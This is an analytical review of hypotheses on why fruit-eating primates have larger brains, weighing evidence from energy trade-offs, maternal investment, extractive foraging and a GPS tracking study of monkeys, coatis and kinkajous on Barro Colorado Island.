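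In *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered the same difficulty with a single species, the Minshan toad of the eastern Tibetan Plateau. They weighed the brains and organs of toads from three sites between 2,594 and 3,441 meters above sea level. Toads with larger brains also had larger guts, livers, kidneys, lungs and testes. The researchers had expected them to have smaller organs, especially at the highest site, where food is scarce and the active season is short. The only trade-off was in females from the middle site, where those with larger brains had smaller ovaries.

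That single result is weak, because the team compared seven organs at three sites, and about one of those 21 comparisons should appear significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. Deng and colleagues still conclude that their findings do not universally contradict the expensive brain hypothesis, because trade-offs may depend on how harsh the environment is. They also acknowledge that some toads may get more food than others. A well-fed toad can grow more of everything, which would hide any trade-off between its organs. Comparisons within a species can therefore miss a trade-off that matters over evolutionary time. Fish and other amphibians have provided better evidence for a trade-off between brain and gut, including a breeding experiment on guppies.

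### Lean seasons

Seasonal food shortages allow a sharper test. Species in highly seasonal habitats should have smaller brains if scarcity mainly limits brain size, and larger ones if it mainly favors cleverness.

Van Woerden and colleagues compared species in three groups of primates: lemurs and lorises, the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia, and the monkeys of the Americas. Isler and van Schaik, who worked on these studies, stress the difference between how seasonal a habitat is and how much an animal's diet changes over the year. In all three groups, species whose diets varied more in energy content had smaller brains. Among the monkeys and apes, larger-brained species also had steadier diets than expected for their habitats, which looks like cognitive buffering.

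Species with steady diets might have larger brains because steady food allowed larger brains to evolve, or because cleverer animals made their own diets steadier. The correlation with diet is therefore less useful for choosing between these explanations than it first appears. Lemurs and lorises are more informative because they showed no sign of this buffering, so cleverness is less likely to explain their steady diets. Some lemurs get through the dry season by hibernating and living on stored fat, which does not require a large brain.

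Habitat is a fairer measure because animals can't change how seasonal it is. *Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* used climate and satellite data to measure seasonality across the ranges of living primates and found no correlation with relative brain size, in primates as a whole or within any of the three groups. If shortage both limits brain size and favors greater intelligence, the two effects could cancel out, but the result would be the same if seasonality had nothing to do with brain size. The evidence for buffering makes canceling effects plausible in monkeys and apes. They can't explain the result in lemurs and lorises, though, because a limit with no buffering should have left smaller brains in more seasonal habitats.

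Results from other animals differ. *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs* reports smaller brains where conditions are more seasonal, but it cites a study that found larger brains in birds from more variable environments. Isler and van Schaik expect the bird pattern only where the energy limit is weak. To test that, researchers would need to measure the strength of the limit independently of brain size.

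A steady food supply may matter more for brain size than a rich one. Isler and van Schaik found that maximum lifespan and diet quality together explained about 43 percent of the variation in relative brain size among non-human primates. Replacing diet quality with the stability of the diet over the year raised the figure to 51.5 percent, and adding diet quality back did not significantly improve the fit. The two diet measures overlap so much in this sample that the regression cannot rule out a role for richness. Still, fruit-eaters might owe part of their larger brain size to a dependable food supply rather than to energy-rich food.

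### Brain size is not brain cost

These comparisons use brain size to estimate how much energy a brain uses. This is reliable only if a gram of brain uses about the same amount of energy in every species, which researchers have seldom checked. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, removed the brains of worker ants from 11 species and measured how much energy the intact brains used. All the species live mainly on seeds and breed once a year, so differences in diet could hardly explain the results.

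The brain accounted for 38 percent of resting energy use in the ant species with the smallest workers and 6 percent in the species with the largest. Smaller ants had larger brains for their size and used more energy per gram of brain. Across the 11 species, the brain's total energy use rose with its mass up to about 0.15 milligrams and then fell slightly, so some of the heaviest brains used a little less energy than lighter ones. More recently evolved species used less energy per gram of brain, which Perl and colleagues interpret as selection for lower energy use.

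If something similar happened in primates, a lineage could evolve a larger brain without eating more or giving anything up. If brain tissue used 20 percent less energy per gram, a brain could be 25 percent larger and still use the same total energy. Researchers looking for a smaller gut or slower breeding to offset the larger brain would then find neither.

Ants are only distantly related to primates, and the harvester ants varied widely in body size, which comparisons of fruit-eaters with leaf-eaters correct for. Primate brains may be much more uniform in how much energy they use per gram. But the usual test assumes that they are, and if it finds no trade-off, the reason could be that the extra tissue used little energy.

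### Why spend the energy on a brain?

Neither the expensive tissue hypothesis nor the expensive brain hypothesis explains why an ape that saved 9.5 watts by shrinking its gut would use that energy for a larger brain instead of for growth or more young. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* describes the expensive brain hypothesis as a complement to hypotheses about what brains are for.

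Aiello lists several pressures that might have made a larger brain worthwhile, including life in large groups, social scheming and the difficulty of clambering through trees with a heavy body. Other possible pressures are hunting, extracting hidden food and remembering where fruit grows. If one of these food-related pressures was responsible, food both permitted a larger brain and selected for it. Weighing guts and measuring metabolic rates would not reveal that selection.

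## How mothers might pay for a larger brain

A mammal's brain mostly grows before the animal can feed itself. In 1981 the anthropologist Robert Martin proposed that brain size is limited by the energy a mother can supply to her young, rather than by the energy an adult can spare. Martin and Isler (2010) restated the idea and defended it against its critics in *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution*.

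### Martin's argument

A mother supplies energy to her offspring's brain through the placenta during pregnancy and through her milk until weaning. The total depends on how long pregnancy and lactation last and on how fast she can supply energy, which Martin links to her basal metabolic rate. Since the brain grows little after weaning, this total largely determines its adult size.

Martin and Isler used a rough measure of the energy that a mother puts into each offspring before birth:

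energy per offspring = gestation length × basal metabolic rate ÷ litter size

The measure multiplies a mother's metabolic rate by the length of her pregnancy and divides the result by the number of infants in her litter. In 72 species whose young open their eyes at or soon after birth, larger-brained species tended to score higher on it, with a correlation of 0.40 after correction for adult mass, newborn mass and ancestry. In 147 species with more helpless young, the correlation was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. In these species, much of the brain's growth happens after birth and is fuelled by milk, which the measure leaves out.

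The expensive tissue hypothesis requires an animal to keep its gut small for as long as it has a large brain. On Martin's account, the mother instead needs extra energy while she is breeding, and her offspring can meet the brain's energy needs later in some other way. In the earlier model, the ceiling E would then depend on how much energy a mother can spare during pregnancy and lactation.

Martin and Isler doubt that adult metabolism can explain much of the variation in relative brain size, which is 25-fold across mammals, because metabolic rate for a given body size varies only fourfold. Primates also have larger brains than other mammals without having higher metabolic rates. At birth, a primate's brain is already about twice as heavy as that of another newborn mammal of the same body mass. Newborn primates are not unusually small for their mothers, so the mothers must be putting more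 into the fetal brain.

The link between brain size and pregnancy length was reported before the hypothesis was proposed. Sacher and Staffeldt (1974), in *Relation of Gestation Time to Brain Weight for Placental Mammals*, studied 91 species, and Martin and Isler repeated the comparison with 92. Gestation length accounted for 84 percent of the variation in newborn brain mass and 72 percent in newborn body mass. Sacher and Staffeldt explained the link differently. They thought that the brain is the slowest organ to grow and limits how fast the rest of the body grows, so a pregnancy lasts as long as the brain needs. A long pregnancy would then be a result of a large brain, and the correlation would look the same.

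### The objection from shared ancestry

Several biologists objected that the correlations might come from shared ancestry. Mark Pagel and Paul Harvey reduced the problem in 1988 by comparing families of mammals instead of species. They found no significant link between metabolic rate and adult brain size, though gestation length still correlated with newborn brain size. In 1999 Robert Barton reported that neither metabolic rate nor gestation length predicted adult brain size in primates after controlling for ancestry.

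Barton used independent contrasts, a method that compares the differences between related species instead of the species themselves. Martin replied that this magnifies errors in the data. Suppose two closely related monkeys have brains of 60 and 62 grams, and each figure could be wrong by 1 gram. That error is small compared with either brain, but it is half the difference between them. Poor measurements can therefore easily hide a real correlation between such differences.

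When Aiello and Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis, they relied on a study of 174 mammals that had found no significant link between metabolic rate and brain size. Rodents made up about 45 percent of the sample, and an error in an earlier paper had added 0.59 grams to the recorded brain mass of every rodent species, which is more than a whole mouse brain weighs. When Isler and van Schaik corrected the figures, the link became significant.

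Martin also ran the contrasts on 51 species. Metabolic rate still correlated with adult brain size, at 0.465, but gestation length no longer did so significantly. This was the opposite of what Pagel and Harvey had found, which suggests that such results depended heavily on the sample and the method. Isler and van Schaik's later analysis of 347 mammals supported Martin on metabolic rate. Martin's reply defends the correlation convincingly, but it does not show that the correlation reflects the mother's metabolism in particular, because comparisons across species use the same metabolic rate for mothers as for adults in general.

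### Matching brain growth to stages of care

A better test matches each stage of brain growth with the mother's care at that stage. Barton and Capellini (2011), in *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, did this for 128 species of placental mammal, using phylogenetic regression. Species with longer pregnancies had newborns with larger brains for their body size, and the length of lactation made no difference. In the 96 species with suitable data on growth after birth, brains grew more during that period where lactation was longer, and the length of pregnancy made no difference.

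If large-brained mammals simply did everything slowly, the lengths of gestation and lactation should each have correlated with brain growth both before and after birth. The results also weaken one argument for cognitive buffering, that larger-brained mammals live longer. When Barton and Capellini accounted for the lengths of gestation and lactation, lifespan no longer predicted brain size.

Their evidence on metabolism is thinner, since the necessary data were available for only about 45 of the species. In these, a higher metabolic rate went with a larger brain at birth, even among species with equally long pregnancies. After birth, the link disappeared when they left humans out. An effect confined to growth before birth is easier to explain by the mother's metabolism than by the energy an adult needs to run its brain.

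Barton and Capellini found no relationship across 48 species between brain growth after birth and the fat, protein, sugar or energy content of the milk. Brain growth also did not vary with the milk energy each infant took in per day, although that sample was about half the size. Mothers of large-brained young seem to nurse for longer, but there is no sign that they supply more energy per day.

### Marsupials and bats

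Marsupials such as kangaroos and opossums have basal metabolic rates about a third lower than those of placental mammals of the same size. Their pregnancies can be as short as 12 days, and lactation may last 20 times as long as pregnancy. In *Brain size, life history, and metabolism at the marsupial/placental dichotomy* (2010), Weisbecker and Goswami compared the brains of 197 marsupials and 457 placentals. Marsupial brains were not systematically smaller, and much of the apparent gap came from including primates among the placentals. Marsupials weighing less than about 43 grams had larger brains, on average, than placentals of similar size. Isler disputed the comparison, but Weisbecker and Goswami (2011) replied that the result for small marsupials did not depend on which slope they used to correct for body size.

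Fewer species had the data needed to test the effects of metabolism and maternal care. Among 69 placentals, metabolic rate explained about 11 percent of the variation in relative brain size after correction for ancestry, but it explained essentially none among 45 marsupials. In both groups, larger-brained species weaned their young later and had smaller litters. Weisbecker and Goswami suggest that a placental mother's metabolism affects the fetal brain because the placenta connects her to the fetus for most of a long pregnancy, whereas a marsupial placenta works for only a few days. If adults needed a high metabolic rate to run a large brain, the link should have appeared in marsupials too.

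The lack of a positive link between metabolic rate and brain size in marsupials is weaker evidence than it seems, because marsupials of a given body size differ little in metabolic rate, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Some of the body-size data were also wrong. In *Reassessing the Relationship between Brain Size, Life History, and Metabolism*, Weisbecker and Goswami (2014) corrected these data and still found no positive link, but did find some evidence of a negative one. Weaning age and litter size remained the best predictors of brain size. A later study, *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations*, found an unambiguous association only with litter size, so the role of long lactation in marsupials is less certain.

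The metabolic part of the hypothesis also fails in bats, which are placental mammals. Jones and MacLarnon (2004), in *Affording larger brains*, used data on 313 bat species to test whether mammals supply a large brain through a higher adult metabolic rate, a smaller gut, or the mother's energy, and found little or no support for any of these explanations. Gestation length and body mass together explained 95.9 percent of the variation in brain mass, though body mass probably accounts for most of that, as it does across mammals. Gestation length also had an effect of its own, which is consistent with the part of Martin's hypothesis that concerns the duration of care.

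Martin and Isler point out that some bats hibernate and have unusual breeding cycles, which might hide an effect of metabolism. In *Neonatal maturity as the key to understanding brain size evolution*, Weisbecker and Goswami report that larger-brained carnivores have heavier newborns and smaller litters, but no higher metabolic rates. Lorises seem to grow larger brains through longer gestation and lactation, while the largest-brained lemur in the same study seemed to rely on a faster metabolism and slower gut growth.

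### Fathers, helpers and eggs

In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023), van Schaik and colleagues extended the argument to any energy that a parent or helper gives the young, including food, egg yolk and body heat. A large brain needs the most energy while it is growing, but it can't help an animal find food until it has developed and the animal has practiced. They call this the bootstrapping problem. A young animal that had to feed itself could not get enough energy to grow the brain it would need to find that much food.

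Chicks that can feed themselves soon after hatching have well-developed brains at first, but grow into adults with smaller brains than chicks whose parents bring food to the nest. This counted against Martin's original version, which emphasized the supply before birth or hatching, but it makes sense if feeding after hatching matters too. Across 1,176 bird species, those that fed their young for longer tended to have larger adult brains. Mammal species in which others help the mother to feed or carry her young also tend to have larger brains, and help from fathers has a stronger effect than help from other group members.

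Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, used newborn size as a measure of how much parents had invested by birth or hatching. In 855 mammals and 1,136 birds, species with larger newborns had larger adult brains for their body size. Their estimates imply that doubling newborn mass goes with a brain about 22 percent larger in mammals and 27 percent larger in birds. They also tested possible causal paths in a smaller sample, where newborn size and body temperature predicted brain size but basal metabolic rate had no direct effect.

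A mother's metabolism could still affect brain size indirectly, by allowing her to produce a larger newborn. But Barton and Capellini had found that metabolic rate predicted brain size even among newborns of equal mass, and that should have appeared as a direct effect unless growth after birth had obscured it. Song and colleagues also accounted for body temperature, which the earlier studies had not. The case for metabolic rate is therefore weaker than it was when Martin and Isler defended it.

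### What the mother eats

The hypothesis can explain why fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters only if a mother's food affects her energy turnover, which in turn affects her offspring's brain. Martin and Isler cite evidence that leaf-eating mammals have lower basal metabolic rates than fruit-eaters, and argue that this would limit fetal brain growth. The lower metabolic rate could also explain why Aiello and Wheeler found smaller brains in primates with larger guts. Leaves require a large gut and are associated with a slow metabolism, so large guts and small brains would occur together even if the gut took no energy from the brain.

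Fruit-eating bats have larger brains and higher metabolic rates than insect-eating bats, and also larger guts, because fruit takes more gut to digest than insects do. Martin and Isler count this pattern in favor of the maternal hypothesis, but it is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis's first step, which links diet to metabolic rate. Insects are rich food, so the low metabolic rate of the bats that eat them can't result from a poor diet. Metabolic rate may also differ between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters for reasons other than how much energy their food provides.

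The link between a mother's energy turnover and her offspring's brain relies on basal metabolic rate as a stand-in. Researchers measure this rate in resting animals that are not breeding, so it is only a rough guide to how much energy a pregnant or nursing female can pass on. None of these comparisons tracked energy from a mother's food to her infant's brain. Milk comes closest to a direct measurement, but Barton and Capellini found no effect for it.

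The length of maternal care is the best-supported factor, but its connection with diet is an assumption. A reliable supply of fruit might let a female carry and nurse an infant for longer, or it might make the infant grow faster so that she weans it sooner. The length of care can explain the difference in brain size between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters only if fruit-eaters care for their young longer than leaf-eaters of the same size, and do so because of their food.

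### Time to learn

Long care also gives young animals time to learn, so energy is not the only possible explanation for its link with brain size. Van Schaik and colleagues note that many young mammals can recognize and process ordinary foods by about the time of weaning, but master extractive foraging and tool use later. A youngster that gets food from its parents can practice on a hard-shelled fruit and fail without going hungry. If difficult food favors both a larger brain and a longer period of learning, brain size and parental care will increase together even where energy is not the main limit on brain size.

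Barton and Capellini have some evidence that learning does not explain the link between lactation and brain growth. If it did, brain growth should also go with a longer juvenile period after weaning, but the association they found was not statistically significant. It was close to the threshold, however, and infants can learn a good deal about food while they are still nursing, so the length of lactation measures time for learning as well as the supply of milk.

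Cleverness may also help parents find enough food for their young as well as themselves. Once the analysis of 1,176 birds took provisioning into account, the correlations between brain size and most measures of cognitive demand, such as group size, almost disappeared. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest this may be because provisioning depends on the same cognitive abilities and is easier to measure precisely.

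Birds that form lasting pairs have large brains, and some researchers had taken this as a sign that living with a partner demands intelligence. Weisbecker and Goswami describe a study by Shultz and Dunbar that concluded instead that two parents can feed chicks that are more helpless, which allows the chicks to grow larger brains.

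## Finding and extracting food as a cognitive problem

On the demand reading, fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters because fruit is harder to get. For difficult food to favor a larger brain, some diets must pose harder problems than others, animals with larger brains must solve those problems better, and animals that solve them better must leave more surviving young.

### Where, when and how

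To get food, an animal may have to remember where it grows, predict when it will be ripe, or work out how to extract it from a shell or hiding place.

Suppose 100 trees of one species stand in a monkey's home range and 5 of them have ripe fruit this week. A monkey that remembers where every tree is but knows nothing about ripening can travel straight from one tree to the next, but it will find ripe fruit on only about one visit in 20. If it also remembers which trees ripened early last year, it can skip many of the trees without ripe fruit. If the fruit has a hard shell, the monkey also needs a way to open it.

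In the field, an animal with good spatial memory should take short, direct routes, and one with good timing should rarely visit bare trees. An animal skilled at extraction should get more out of each item, or eat foods that other species leave alone. A species could be good at one of these skills and ordinary at the others, so a test of one is weak evidence about the rest.

### Spider monkeys and howlers

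The anthropologist Katharine Milton began following howler monkeys on Barro Colorado Island, in Panama, in 1974, when biologists still thought food was easy to find in the forest canopy. She recounts in *Diet and Primate Evolution*, published in Scientific American, that the howlers passed over much of the food within reach and sought out particular leaves and fruits from many plants. Leaves often contain toxic chemicals as well as fiber, and many plant foods lack some nutrient that an animal needs. Even a leaf-eater has to choose carefully, so eating leaves and eating fruit differ in difficulty only by degree.

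Milton (1981), in *Distribution Patterns of Tropical Plant Foods as an Evolutionary Stimulus*, argued that the predictability of plant foods in space and time had stimulated mental development in primates. Memory is of little use for finding fruit if the fruit is everywhere, or if it appears in different places every year. But where fruit was scattered and predictable, a primate that knew the locations and the fruiting schedule could go directly to its food instead of spending time and energy searching. Milton thought that social life also helped primates find food, because relatives in a stable group could pass on what they knew about the area.

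One study of whether finding food demands a large brain compared howlers and spider monkeys. The two are about the same size, live entirely in trees and eat almost nothing but plants, but a spider monkey's brain weighs about twice as much as a howler's. For most of the year, howlers split their feeding time about equally between young leaves and fruit, and they ate almost only leaves when fruit ran short. Fruit often made up 90 percent of the spider monkeys' diet, and more than half even in lean times, according to Discover's *Gut Thinking*. Spider monkeys often visited five, ten or more fruiting trees in a day, while howlers used one or two.

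Milton predicted that other fruit-eating primates would also have larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size, and published brain measurements matched the prediction. But the hypothesis that better food supplies the energy for large brains predicts the same pattern.

The two monkeys also differ in digestion. When she put colored plastic markers in their food, the markers took about 20 hours to pass through howlers and 4 hours to pass through spider monkeys. The howlers' colons were considerably longer and wider, and fermentation supplied up to 31 percent of their daily energy needs. The monkey with the smaller brain therefore has the larger gut, as Aiello and Wheeler would expect. Spider monkeys also cover a much larger home range and keep in touch with scattered companions by calling, which might demand a good memory even if finding fruit did not. We can't tell from one pair of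 species which of these differences mattered for brain size.

### Food in shells and hiding places

Four years before Milton's paper, Parker and Gibson proposed that the difficulty was getting at the food. Their extractive foraging hypothesis concerns embedded foods, such as nuts in shells or grubs in wood, which an animal has to remove from a casing or surrounding material. *Extractive Foraging Hypothesis*, in the *Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science*, summarizes the proposal as the idea that intelligent tool use arose as an adaptation for exploiting a variety of these foods, which are rich in energy but limited to certain places and seasons. In this account, the larger brains of great apes and hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) arose as part of the same adaptation.

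The variety matters to the argument. An animal that ate one kind of nut all year could evolve jaws strong enough to crack it. But an animal that opens nuts in one season and digs for grubs in another can hardly evolve a separate anatomical tool for each, so it would gain more from a general ability to work out how objects behave.

Parker and Gibson thought this ability had evolved twice, once among the ancestors of capuchin monkeys and once in the lineage of apes and humans. *ASPM and the Evolution of Cerebral Cortical Size*, a study of Costa Rican monkeys, reports that capuchins spend about half the day searching for and extracting embedded foods. Squirrel monkeys, which often forage in the same places, tend to pick invertebrates off exposed surfaces.

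The hypothesis predicts that species that extract many kinds of seasonal food should have larger brains and use tools more often, whether or not they eat much fruit. But like Milton's hypothesis, it concerns foods that are rich in energy as well as hard to obtain, so a correlation between extraction and brain size would not by itself rule out an energetic explanation.

Critics doubted that extraction was especially demanding. King pointed out in 1986 that several primate species extract food while rarely or never handling objects in complex ways. In 1992 Dunbar, who favored group size as the explanation, found no support for extractive foraging. Parker (2015), in *Re-evaluating the extractive foraging hypothesis*, questioned Dunbar's brain data, choice of species and measure of extractive foraging, and argued that extraction and social life need not be rival explanations. How extraction is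 measured matters because a study that groups monkeys that peel fruit with monkeys that crack nuts with stones could easily miss an effect of the harder task.

A small experiment shows how hard it is to test the idea in individual animals. Jalles-Filho and da Cunha (2008), in *Manipulation and Tool Use in captive Yellow-Breasted Capuchin Monkeys*, recorded how much time six capuchins spent manipulating objects, then gave each one a transparent box containing maize, along with stones for breaking the lid. Five of the six used the stones. The monkeys that manipulated objects most were no more likely to use tools, with a rank correlation of −0.31, but with five animals only a near-perfect correlation would have been statistically significant. The experiment also measured how much the monkeys handled objects, whereas Parker and Gibson were mainly interested in how many different ways they did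 so.

Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016), in *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, provide stronger evidence. They watched adults of 36 primate species handle food in zoos and sorted the animals' actions into eight types. The simplest used one hand with the fingers moving together, and the hardest used both hands on different objects, such as a stick and a fruit. Species that could perform a harder action could usually perform the easier ones too, which supports treating the eight types as a scale of difficulty.

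Species that scored higher on this scale had larger brains for their body size and did better on cognitive tests. Tool users also scored higher. Extractive foragers did too, but their difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Differences in what the keepers provided do not fully explain the scores. At one French zoo, all the primates received similar chopped fruit, yet the hardest action ranged from level 1 in some species to level 6 in others.

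The researchers also scored each species' natural diet by how much energy it was likely to yield, from 8 for insects down to 1 for mature leaves. Diet quality did not affect the relationship between brain size and food handling, so richer food alone is unlikely to explain it. But the correlation can't show whether difficult food favored larger brains, or whether brains that had grown for another reason made the animals better at handling food. An earlier study of carnivores found no link between brain size and forelimb dexterity, so the relationship may not hold in other mammals.

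### Do larger brains make better foragers?

Cognitive tests give some evidence that larger brains help. *ASPM and the Evolution of Cerebral Cortical Size* reports that spider monkeys have outperformed squirrel monkeys and macaques in memory experiments. According to Dunbar and Shultz, several analyses of birds and primates have also found that larger-brained species more often discover new foods or new ways to reach them.

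Fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters differ in relative brain size, but some of these results concern absolute brain size. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes a comparison of mammals and birds in which performance on tests of self-control increased with absolute brain size but was not strongly linked to relative brain size. A large animal with an ordinary brain for its body might therefore do better than a small animal with an unusually large brain for its body. If finding fruit depends on the total amount of brain tissue, relative brain size is the wrong measure of how well a species can do it.

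There is even less evidence that better foraging helps an animal raise more young. Besides Altmann's study of six baboons, Dunbar and Shultz mention evidence linking inventive foraging in birds to survival in challenging habitats. That is relevant, but a species may persist in a harsh place for many reasons, and the comparison does not show that its more inventive members raised more young.

Dunbar and Shultz also argue that clever foraging can explain primates' large brains only if primates do something that other mammals don't, since otherwise primates wouldn't need the larger brain.

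### Four fruit-eaters on one island

Hirsch, Kays and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter*, made that comparison on Barro Colorado Island. Researchers studying wild fruit-eaters seldom know where all the fruit is, so they can't tell a good route from a bad one. For about three months a year, however, the island's fruit-eating mammals feed mainly on a single tree species, *Dipteryx oleifera*. Its bright purple flowers are visible from above, so the team photographed the forest from drones during the flowering season and mapped almost every tree that would later bear fruit.

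They then tracked two primates, white-faced capuchins and spider monkeys, and two smaller-brained relatives of the raccoon, kinkajous and coatis. Over two fruiting seasons, GPS collars recorded each animal's position every four minutes during its active hours. Accelerometers in the collars showed whether an animal in a tree was active or resting. The team excluded animals with too little data and those in the same social group as another collared animal, which left 42.

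For each day, the researchers reconstructed the animal's path and calculated

path efficiency = time active in *Dipteryx* trees ÷ distance traveled

The researchers ignored visits shorter than a minute, which were probably too brief for an animal to eat a fruit. If larger-brained animals plan better routes, the two monkeys should have spent more time feeding for each kilometer they traveled.

The encephalization quotient in the table below is the ratio of a species' brain size to the size expected for a mammal of its body mass. A capuchin's brain is about four times as large as expected, while a coati's is only 16 percent larger than expected. The last column is the average active time divided by the average distance.

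| Species | Animals | Brain mass (g) | Encephalization quotient | Active time in trees (min per day) | Distance (m per day) | Active minutes per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin | 8 | 70 | 4.16 | 83 | 3,505 | 24 |
| Spider monkey | 8 | 105 | 2.93 | 119 | 3,065 | 39 |
| Kinkajou | 11 | 33 | 1.87 | 76 | 2,921 | 26 |
| Coati | 15 | 44 | 1.16 | 138 | 3,503 | 39 |

Neither relative nor absolute brain size predicts performance among these species. Coatis have the smallest brains for their body size but perform as well as spider monkeys, while capuchins have the largest and perform worst. A capuchin's brain also weighs about 60 percent more than a coati's.

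These figures are only a rough guide because they are ratios of averages, while the team analyzed each day separately. If an animal is active in the trees for 100 minutes on each of two days and travels 2 kilometers on the first day and 4 on the second, its daily efficiency averages 37.5 minutes per kilometer, but dividing its total time by its total distance gives 33.3.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the daily values, allowing for differences between individuals, and then compared the species in pairs. The monkeys were not significantly more efficient in these comparisons. With only eight animals of each monkey species, the researchers could have missed a real difference, but even the averages show little sign of a general primate advantage.

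The measure leaves out other fruit that the animals ate. The team followed some of the recorded routes on foot and estimated that *Dipteryx* made up 80 percent of the fruit in the capuchins' diet, 85 percent in the spider monkeys', 76 percent in the kinkajous' and 99 percent in the coatis'. Dividing the rough ratios by these shares gives about 30, 46, 34 and 40 minutes per kilometer. Spider monkeys then rank above coatis, but capuchins still have the lowest ratio, and the average for the two monkeys is almost the same as for the other two species. In its own analysis, the team reached the same conclusion with and without this correction.

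Clever animals might also eat their fill quickly and spend the rest of the day resting or socializing, which would lower their whole-day efficiency. Hirsch and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the first two hours and the first four hours of activity, when the animals should be hungriest. All the species took more efficient routes then, but the monkeys still had no advantage.

All four species found fruit trees far more often than they would have by moving at random. The researchers simulated random movement in two ways, one of which reproduced features of each animal's real movement. The simulated animals found less than one *Dipteryx* tree a day, while the real ones visited between 4 and 12 on average. This supports the premise that finding fruit is a real problem, at least for an animal that moves at random. It also suggests that a mammal can solve it well without a monkey's brain.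 The solution may not require much planning. Hirsch and colleagues cite research in which capuchins produced fairly efficient routes by following simple rules, with no sign of advanced planning.

### How far the result reaches

The sample of 42 animals is respectable for a tracking study, but it provides only one evolutionary comparison, because both larger-brained species are primates and both smaller-brained ones belong to the raccoon family. The two groups may differ in digestion, senses and the energy they use to move, and any of these differences could hide an advantage from better planning. For example, a coati that found a tree by smell might do as well as a monkey that remembered it.

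The measure of efficiency counts minutes rather than food, so an animal that ate twice as fast and left the tree in half the time would seem half as efficient. The researchers acknowledge that the species may differ in how quickly they eat the fruit and how much nutrition they get from it. Distance is also only a rough measure of effort, since a coati probably uses less energy traveling a kilometer on the ground than a capuchin uses climbing and leaping the same distance.

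The four species faced different scales of spatial puzzle, although Hirsch and colleagues say the puzzle was the same for all of them. Spider monkeys ranged over an average of 770 hectares, about half the island, while kinkajous used 30. If the trees were evenly spread, a spider monkey would have about 26 times as many to keep track of as a kinkajou. It might therefore need a better memory to match the efficiency of an animal with a much smaller range. Coatis are harder to explain this way, because they used slightly more land than capuchins and still did better on the rough ratios.

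The study was possible because one fruit dominated the season, but this also made finding food simpler. Under Milton's hypothesis, a good memory should help most at other times of year, when an animal has to keep track of many species that ripen on different schedules. Fruit might also have been so plentiful that efficient routes hardly mattered. Hirsch and colleagues reject this because the animals did far better than chance and were most efficient when hungry. This evidence shows that the animals had some reason to forage well, but not that the task was hard enough to reveal differences in ability.

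The study did not test timing or extraction. A monkey might take an ordinary route but arrive when a tree has the most ripe fruit. Hirsch and colleagues cite evidence that brown capuchins use memory to predict how much fruit a tree will have. The researchers write in The Conversation that preliminary analyses of their tracking data did not support better timing as an explanation for large brains, though they want more detailed studies.

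Extraction remains a stronger candidate. Of the four species, capuchins have the largest relative brain size and are the only ones researchers have seen using tools in the wild. *Habitual stone-tool-aided extractive foraging in white-faced capuchins* suggests that extracting food may matter most as a fallback when other food is scarce. If so, a study done while a favorite fruit was in season would miss much of the value of extraction. One tool-using species is weak evidence, however, and the comparison of 36 primates is a better reason to take the idea seriously.

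### One form of the demand reading

The result counts most heavily against one version of the feedback loop between diet and brain size, the claim that primates evolved large brains because these let them take better routes between fruit trees. Hirsch and colleagues add that navigation depends mainly on the hippocampus, which has not expanded in larger-brained primates. Most of the growth has been in the neocortex and the cerebellum. This agrees with the tracking data and makes route-finding seem a poor explanation for the growth in those two regions.

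This claim could still be true in a narrower form. Selection acts on differences within a species, so the direct question is whether larger-brained capuchins find fruit more efficiently than smaller-brained ones. Comparing capuchins with coatis can't answer that, because each species may already have the brain size that suits its way of life. The study also included no leaf-eaters, so it bears less directly on the difference in brain size between fruit-eating and leaf-eating primates. *Where and what?* compared three primate species in semi-free conditions and found that the more frugivorous species foraged more efficiently, so diet may still be related to foraging skill among primates.

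Hirsch and colleagues' evidence against better routes does not show that richer food permitted larger brains, because they did not measure how much energy the animals took in or how much their brains used. If anything, their choice of species makes the simplest energetic account harder to support, since kinkajous and coatis ate the same rich fruit as the monkeys but have much smaller brains for their size. Sharing a rich food for three months of the year is evidently not enough to produce a brain as relatively large as a monkey's. The diets of kinkajous and coatis may be poorer or less reliable during the rest of the year, or something other than energy may limit their brain size.

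## What comparisons between species can separate

Researchers on Barro Colorado Island could map nearly every fruit tree and follow each animal's route because they studied only four species. Nobody can do that for a hundred species, so broad comparisons rely on skull volumes, a family tree and brief descriptions of how each species lives. Researchers have used these to try to work out whether brains grew or shrank when diets changed, which features of foraging go with a larger brain, whether diet or brain size changed first, and whether the pattern holds outside primates.

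### Did fruit-eaters' brains grow or leaf-eaters' brains shrink?

An ordinary phylogenetic regression can show that fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters differ in brain size, but not which group's brain size changed. Grabowski and colleagues also object that it treats species as if they adapted instantly to a new diet. A lineage that began eating leaves a million years ago counts as much as one that has eaten them for 20 million, although its brain has had far less time to respond.

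In their model, each lineage has a best brain size, which depends on its diet and social life, and it moves toward that size at a limited speed. Leaving out the effect of body size, the change per unit of time is

change in log brain size = −α × (log brain size − best log brain size) + random change

A larger α means faster adaptation. The half-life, ln 2 ÷ α, is the time a lineage takes to cover half the distance to its best brain size. Suppose a lineage switches to eating leaves, the best brain for a leaf-eater is 20 percent smaller, and the half-life is 4 million years. The brain should then be about 11 percent smaller after 4 million years and 15 percent smaller after 8 million.

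The main analysis covered 128 species. For primates as a whole, the estimated half-life was about 2.6 times the age of the 73-million-year family tree. At that speed no primate has come close to its best brain size, so the team instead reported trends, meaning the rates at which lineages with different habits drift apart. Among species in which several males and several females mate with one another, the trend for leaf-eaters was 0.67 ± 0.54 lower than for other species, in natural-log units over 73 million years. Among species in which a male's range overlaps those of several females, it was 0.44 ± 0.53 lower.

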